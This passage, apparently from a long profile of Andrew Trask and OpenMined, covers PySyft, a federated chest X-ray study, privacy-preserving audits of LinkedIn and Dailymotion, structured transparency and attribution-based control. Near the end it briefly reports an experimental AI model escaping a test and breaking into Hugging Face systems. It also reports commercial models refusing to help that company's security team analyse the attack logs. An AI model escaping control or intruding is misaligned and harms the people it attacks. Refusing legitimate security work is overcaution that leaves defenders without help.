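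The paper, which presents a rival system for medical research, scores PySyft against five requirements. PySyft fully meets only the one about owners' control. It doesn't convert data from different hospitals to a common format, which is often a large part of the work in a medical study. Researchers have to look for suitable datasets by hand, and the system doesn't track versions of an analysis. A result also loses its link to the code that produced it, which would matter to anyone checking a published finding.

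### Chest X-rays

The best-known medical use of these tools is a 2021 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, led by Kaissis and Ziller, with Trask as one of many co-authors. The team extended PySyft into PriMIA, a framework for medical images, and trained a network to recognise pneumonia in children's chest X-rays.

The sites that held the X-rays trained the network by federated learning with differential privacy. They combined their updates using secret sharing, so the coordinating server had access only to the total. The network classified X-rays about as well as networks trained in one place without privacy protection.

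Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues also attacked their own system. An update from a site contains traces of the images used to compute it. In a model inversion attack, the attacker starts with a random image and keeps changing it until it would produce the same update, at which point it may resemble a patient's X-ray. With the protections on, the attack recovered no usable images. This is good evidence that the system resists this attack, but protection against untried methods depends on the differential privacy guarantee, which is only as strong as the chosen ε.

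In a final test, the network classified images from a remote user through secure multi-party computation, which hid the network from the user and the images from the network's owner. The study shows that all of these methods can work together on a realistic task, but not that any hospital adopted the system for patient care.

### Audits of social media

OpenMined's main deployment with companies came through the Christchurch Call, a group of governments, companies and civil society organisations that formed after a terrorist attacked Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. In September 2022 the Call's leaders announced an Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, the partners were New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter. OpenMined would build software to let outside researchers study the companies' recommendation algorithms.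 RNZ (2022) quoted Twitter's head of legal and policy, Vijaya Gadde, calling the work "a key building block" for research on algorithms.

The published results come from two other platforms, LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and Dailymotion, a French video site. According to OpenDP, LinkedIn let the researchers remotely query about 70 million rows of data on what its algorithm had shown to users. OpenDP develops the open-source differential privacy library that added noise to the answers. The researchers sent their analyses through PySyft and never saw the rows.

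OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of videos on Dailymotion received 75% of recommendations, whereas LinkedIn's algorithm spread content more evenly. The comparison is hard to interpret because a professional network and a video site would probably differ in this way whatever algorithms they used. The researchers also studied how LinkedIn distributed job postings across industries and how different Dailymotion algorithms treated suggestive content.

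Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) describes the initiative's aim as understanding the role of algorithms in radicalisation. The first phase showed that outsiders can query a company's internal data in this way, but none of these findings concerns radicalisation.

The outcome at Twitter is less clear. Trask announced a partnership with Twitter in a post on OpenMined's website, and Open Collective dates Twitter's funding from February 2022. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) mentions a collaboration with Twitter similar to the one with Dailymotion, but OpenMined's summary of the audits includes no result from Twitter. This may be partly because Twitter changed hands in October 2022, a month after the announcement.

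Other partnerships also have more announcements than results. OpenMined lists posts by Trask about working with PyTorch and with the company apheris on federated learning for mobile phones. Its site also mentions projects under the National AI Research Resource, a US programme, including one on why students stay in education. These projects may well be productive, but the announcements are evidence of intent. The LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits are much stronger evidence that an organisation will let outsiders use the software on its data.

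### Cost and consent

Trask wrote in November 2023, in his *Written Statement for the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, that the technology was "not yet widely deployed". He also argued that outside researchers could now answer almost any statistical question about an AI system without seeing the system or its data. As an example, he said a study of AI and mental health could "in theory" combine a platform's records with data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention without moving either dataset. The LinkedIn and Dailymotion audits were simpler because each dataset could be studied separately.

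One obstacle is the amount of computation required. In the early interview, Trask proposed using homomorphic encryption for small models and multi-party computation, which replaces some of the calculation with network traffic, for large ones. Code requests avoid most of the problem because approved code can run on the owner's machine at ordinary speed. But someone at the hospital or company has to read the code and judge whether its output is safe to release. That takes skilled staff and seems likely to limit how many outside researchers an organisation can serve.

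The other obstacle is that the owner must agree. LinkedIn and Dailymotion chose to take part, but a company with something to hide could decline, or approve only harmless questions. Trask's reply is that the software makes agreement easier. The owner has to decide only whether a particular question deserves an answer, rather than whether to trust a researcher with sensitive data. This helps when an owner is worried about leaks, but does little to persuade one who is worried about what the answer will reveal. Trask accepted in the same statement that the approach needs more participation from industry and new regulatory channels.

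Some critics think the focus on hidden data is too narrow. *The ‘Privacy’ in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026), a report from Maynooth University in Ireland, warns against treating these technologies as a catch-all solution, because protecting people from being identified may draw attention away from other privacy harms. For example, an insurer could learn from perfectly anonymous statistics that people in one district are often ill, and raise prices for everyone who lives there.

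OpenMined now concedes in its *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* that federated learning and secure multi-party computation protect privacy but "still fail to deliver precise control over data usage". A hospital that helps train a model with these methods can keep its records secret, but it can't later choose which of the model's predictions its data will support.

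## Governance research: structured transparency and attribution-based control

Trask's governance research has close ties to the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. His main paper on the subject, published in 2020 when GovAI was part of the University of Oxford, lists his affiliations as GovAI and OpenMined. His tie to the centre is probably loose now. The GovAI page that lists him as an affiliate looks neglected, with an outdated figure for OpenMined's community and nothing he wrote after 2023. When a journal published *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* in April 2025, the author list placed him under Oxford, while some of his co-authors were listed under GovAI.

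### Structured transparency

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020, revised 2024) addresses the common dilemma of whether to share sensitive data and risk misuse, or keep it private and lose the benefits. Trask and Emma Bluemke contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Ben Garfinkel, Claudia Ghezzou Cuervas-Mons and Allan Dafoe. It uses "structured transparency" for any arrangement that enforces set rules on who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested the name.

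The aim is old. A secret ballot lets the public learn the totals but not who voted for whom, and a sniffer dog can show that a bag contains no bomb without anyone opening it. Trask and colleagues divide the aim into five components and illustrate them with the example of a posted letter.

| Component | What it guarantees | In the letter | A digital tool for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People who handle the information can't read it | The envelope | Secure multi-party computation |
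| Output privacy | The recipient can't work out more than the sender meant to reveal | Leaving sensitive details out | Differential privacy |
| Input verification | The information comes from the stated source | The signature | Cryptographic signatures |
| Output verification | Nobody tampered with the information or processed it wrongly | The wax seal | Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it |
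| Flow governance | Nobody can change the rules without the right people's consent | A safe with a combination lock | Secure multi-party computation |

Another of the paper's examples, a researcher who wants the mean weight of newborns in a city, shows why inputs and outputs need separate protection more clearly than a letter, which involves no calculation. Suppose a hospital calculates the mean itself and releases only the result. Ten babies average 3.40 kg on Monday, and after one more birth the average on Tuesday is 3.45 kg. The eleventh baby must weigh 11 × 3.45 − 10 × 3.40 = 3.95 kg. Input privacy held, because the researcher never saw a record, but output privacy failed. Adding a little noise to each average would hide that baby's weight. The researcher might also want output verification, as proof that the hospital ran the calculation they asked for.

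Three problems make these guarantees hard to achieve. The copy problem is that whoever hands over a copy of information loses technical control of its later use. The bundling problem is that one fact often comes attached to others. For example, a driving licence proves its holder's age but also reveals their address, and a date of birth cut out of the licence would not be reliable proof. A trusted third party could inspect the licence and report only the age, but that party would then know everything on the licence and would need oversight too. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

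Cryptography can help a lot with bundling and oversight. It can prove that someone is over 18 without disclosing anything else, and let auditors test records they can't read. Trask and colleagues concede that the copy problem "can never truly be solved" and add that perhaps it shouldn't be. An owner can avoid handing over the data, but whoever receives an answer can still pass it on.

They also concede that the tools enforce bad rules as well as good ones. A company could train an algorithm on people's online activity under perfect encryption, then use what it learned to manipulate them. The paper leaves the choice of rules to other work, mainly the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", which holds that people care less about secrecy than about whether information is shared in a way that suits the setting.

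Some of the paper's examples seem hasty. Smart meters can reveal when a household is at home and even which television channel it is watching, so Trask and colleagues propose that energy companies run calculations on the readings without seeing them. They think verification is probably unnecessary here because nobody has a reason to falsify the data, but customers have an obvious reason if the same readings determine their bills.

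The paper contributes a checklist for identifying which guarantee a system lacks. It reports no experiments, and other people developed the techniques it describes.

### Checking that a model is the one auditors approved

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the checklist to AI models as well as data. Trask is the last of its four authors. The paper adds a fourth obstacle, the edit problem, which is that a recipient can't tell whether someone altered the information before sending it.

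One case that Bluemke and colleagues consider is an education app built on another company's language model. An auditor has tested the model and approved it for use with children, but companies update their models often, so the app's developer needs to know that current answers come from the approved version. The researchers propose a public registry of audited models, along with cryptographic evidence that a given answer came from a model in the registry.

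A standard way to do this would be for the auditor to publish a fingerprint of the model, a short number calculated from all its parameters. Changing any parameter would change the fingerprint. The model's owner would attach a proof to each answer that a model with this fingerprint produced it, and the developer could check the proof without seeing the parameters.

This would show which version of the model is running, but not whether the audit was any good. Even a slight change to the model would produce a new fingerprint and require a new audit. Bluemke and colleagues therefore suggest a network where different groups submit tests, which run on the model owner's computers, and the auditors get back only the results. They don't estimate how much computation the proofs would need, though this could be a serious obstacle for large models.

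Their other cases include outside research on private models, safety monitoring of therapy apps, and joint control of a model by several parties. Joint control was also the goal of Trask's earlier work on model splitting. They also discuss anonymous incident reports. When Microsoft released Bing Chat, people posted many screenshots of its odd behaviour, some of them faked. With the right credentials, an employee could prove that a report came from inside a company without revealing their name.

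Bluemke and colleagues want all these systems to use open, compatible standards, as the internet does, and want people to agree on them before auditing companies build separate products. The comparison with the internet is reasonable, though OpenMined makes open-source software of this kind and would probably benefit from such standards. Their only example of the approach in practice was the Christchurch Call project, which had not yet published any results.

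### Reports with many authors

Trask has also co-authored several large collaborative reports. According to dblp, he was fifteenth of 59 authors on *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), on how outsiders can check AI developers' claims, and fourteenth of 33 on the journal version of *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. *Beyond Release* (2025), on who gets access to generative AI systems and how, had only seven authors, with Trask last. Its first author, Irene Solaiman, had devised the classification of model release methods that Bluemke and colleagues used in 2023.

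*Personhood credentials* (2024), which has 32 authors, is closest to Trask's own framework. It examines how people could prove online that they are human without revealing who they are, which is another case of the bundling problem. Author lists don't show what each person wrote, so these reports are better evidence of who Trask collaborates with than of his influence on policy.

### Attribution-based control

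In 2025 OpenMined proposed attribution-based control, which would let data owners choose which AI predictions their data support, even after the AI is trained, and let users choose which sources each prediction relies on.

In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, Trask and Lacey Strahm, OpenMined's head of policy, present the idea to American policymakers. Their case is mainly economic. Anyone who sells data sells a copy, which the buyer can use to compete with the seller, so most owners don't sell. If owners could control each use and charge for it, as musicians collect royalties, more of them would take part. Trask and Strahm want the US government to fund the work as it once funded ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The defence research agency DARPA would build a first system, the National Science Foundation would subsidise early users, and the standards agency NIST would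 write international standards.

OpenMined's position paper, *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025), gives more technical detail. It lists OpenMined as its only author. A footer on its first page refers to the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but this is weak evidence of acceptance because the conference's template can produce it. NeurIPS accepted 40 of the 496 position papers it fully considered that year, and it is unclear whether this was one of them.

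According to the paper, attribution is lost through addition. Both 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 make 7, so you can't tell from the 7 alone which numbers were added. Training a neural network involves a huge number of such sums. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50, one hospital's data raise it by 0.03 and another's lower it by 0.01. The result, 0.52, doesn't show what either hospital contributed. A log of the changes wouldn't fully solve this, because the second hospital's adjustment depended on the value produced by the first. The paper estimates that the number of paths to trace grows as (w × n)ᵗ for w parameters, n examples and t training steps. With only 10 parameters, 10 examples and 3 steps, that is a million paths.

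This argument is a little too strong. Someone who still has all the data can measure a source's effect by retraining the model without that source. Doing this for a thousand sources takes a thousand extra training runs, so the measurement is mathematically possible but requires a lot of computation.

OpenMined's alternative is to keep contributions separate, as "1, 6", for as long as possible. A model would have two parts. One would hold what nobody owns, such as grammar and logic, and would mix its training data in the usual way. The other would keep what is specific to each source in its own section, which the source's owner could switch on or off for each question.

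OpenMined suggests using differential privacy as a filter to decide which information is shared and which stays source-specific. The noise would hide a company's secret manufacturing process, while a pattern found in thousands of sources would still reach the shared part. But this separates common information from rare information, which isn't quite the intended division. The paper's examples of source-specific knowledge include the capital of France and the rules of chess, which appear in so many places that they would pass through the filter.

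The paper lists three hypotheses that still need testing:

- Privacy filters can separate shared knowledge from source-specific knowledge inside a neural network.
- The source-specific part can be divided further, by source, so that each owner controls a section.
- Sections from different sources can be combined efficiently.

The whole design depends on these, so the title's claim that "existing techniques" can solve the problem is premature. Trask and Strahm go further and call attribution-based control "an achievable present reality".

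### The cost in accuracy

Most of the paper's evidence on cost comes from MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 98.3% | 90% |
| Federated learning, when sites hold different kinds of data | 98.69% | 96.29% |
| PATE | 99.2% | 98.5% |

MNIST is an easy test, so even losses that look small matter. Differential privacy raised the share of digits the network misread nearly sixfold, from 1.7% to 10%. PATE, which has the best result, trains a separate "teacher" network on each portion of the data, has the teachers vote on new examples, adds noise to the vote counts, and trains a final network on the winning answers. OpenMined values it because each teacher belongs to one source. However, a vote count is a sum, and the noise is meant to hide how any one teacher voted, so the final network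 has the problem that OpenMined set out to avoid.

The main evidence from language models is RETRO, a DeepMind system that looks up passages in a database as it writes. Its paper reports that RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-3's performance with 175 billion. This suggests that a model can keep many of its facts outside its parameters. But RETRO's parameters were also trained on text in the ordinary way, so deleting a source from the database wouldn't remove everything the model had learned from it.

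Trask and Strahm also compare the extra computation to that of HTTPS, the encryption that protects ordinary websites. The comparison may be fair for secure enclaves, which are sealed-off areas of a chip, but their plan also uses homomorphic encryption. According to Trask's 2020 paper, that method "requires heavy computation even for relatively simple information flows".

### A million times more data

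Trask and Strahm estimate that the world has digitised 180 to 200 zettabytes of data, "over a million times" more than the leading models trained on. The largest training set in their table, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, is about 180 terabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so by their figures the ratio is about a billion. Elsewhere in the essay they give the ratio as a billion, and use the figure of a million for a comparison with the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages.

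Neither ratio is a good measure of useful training data, because both are based on bytes. An hour of high-definition video can take up 3 gigabytes. Trask and Strahm allow about 6 bytes per token (a word or part of a word), so the video counts as 500 million tokens of text, even if the people in it speak only 10,000 words. The 180-zettabyte figure also seems to match a well-known forecast by the research firm IDC, which covers all data created, captured, copied and consumed in a year. If that is the source, the total includes many copies and a lot of data that nobody kept.

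The position paper compares the text people produce with the text in training sets and finds a far smaller gap. It estimates that people produce 150 trillion tokens a day, or about 55 quadrillion a year, which it says is roughly 3,500 times the size of the largest training sets. For the 20-trillion-token training set in the paper's own chart, the ratio is about 2,750.

Even 150 trillion tokens a day is probably too high. Divided among 8 billion people, it comes to nearly 19,000 tokens each, or about 14,000 words, and hardly anyone writes that much. The figure looks more like an estimate of everything people say aloud, most of which nobody records. The paper also states that email and instant messages alone come to over 1,850 trillion tokens a day, twelve times its total for everything. Perhaps that is the number of tokens in all stored messages. If so, those messages contain about 90 times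 as much text as a 20-trillion-token training set.

Trask and Strahm's case for better data access doesn't depend on there being a million times as much data. Ninety times as much would still be very useful, and, as they argue, hospital records or industrial measurements may be worth more per byte than web pages.

Computing power is another difficulty. Trask and Strahm doubt that AI companies secretly train on 10 to 100 times more data than they admit, because that would take 10 to 100 times more computation. By the same reasoning, training on a million times more data would take about a million times more computation. Looking up the relevant records when someone asks a question would avoid most of this computation, so the proposal makes more sense as a way to consult private data than as a way to train on all of it. They also warned that AI progress could stagnate without access to more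 data, but models have since continued to improve quickly without attribution-based control.

### Reception and progress by late 2026

Little independent criticism of the idea seems to have been published, and much of the favourable coverage originates with OpenMined. For example, AI Alliance's *the week ai sovereignty became an engineering discipline* summarises a talk in which OpenMined's Ronnie Falcon repeated the 180-zettabyte comparison.

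The position paper answers some rival views. Companies that run central models could buy licences from data owners, but OpenMined replies that owners would still have to trust the company, and that separate deals can't cover most of the world's data. Synthetic data, which models generate, can amplify errors and lack variety. Federated learning usually gives one party control of the finished model.

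OpenMined's *What Is “Network Sourced” AI?* describes Syft as a working protocol for releasing limited insights from private collections, and the standards bodies and rating systems as still to come. In the OpenMined design, each source can run its own language model on its own material. The owner controls what leaves, as in PySyft, and can also charge for answers. The system then places the results side by side with their sources.

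This approach gives owners and users control over which sources an answer draws on, because a user can drop a source and ask again. However, the approach doesn't test whether a neural network can separate shared knowledge from source-specific knowledge. If an ordinary language model then combines the results into a single answer, it mixes them together again.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* (summer 2026) applies both of Trask's frameworks to a real incident. An experimental OpenAI model had escaped from a test and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the logs contained malicious code. The team used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, instead.

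OpenMined argues that the provider lacked what the 2020 paper calls input verification. It could not check that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems and that an authorised team was investigating. With proof of both, it could have made a narrow exception. That is a sensible use of the checklist, but the proof would have to remain reliable after the break-in, since an intruder who had stolen the team's credentials could ask for the same exception.

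In the same post, OpenMined argues against merging separately trained models, which Trask and Strahm had suggested a year earlier as one route to attribution-based control. It says that merging makes it "substantially more difficult" to recover sources or change permissions later, and it prefers systems that keep each model separate. OpenMined says it "is now testing" attribution-based control but gives no results, and it invites organisations that use several models to work with it.
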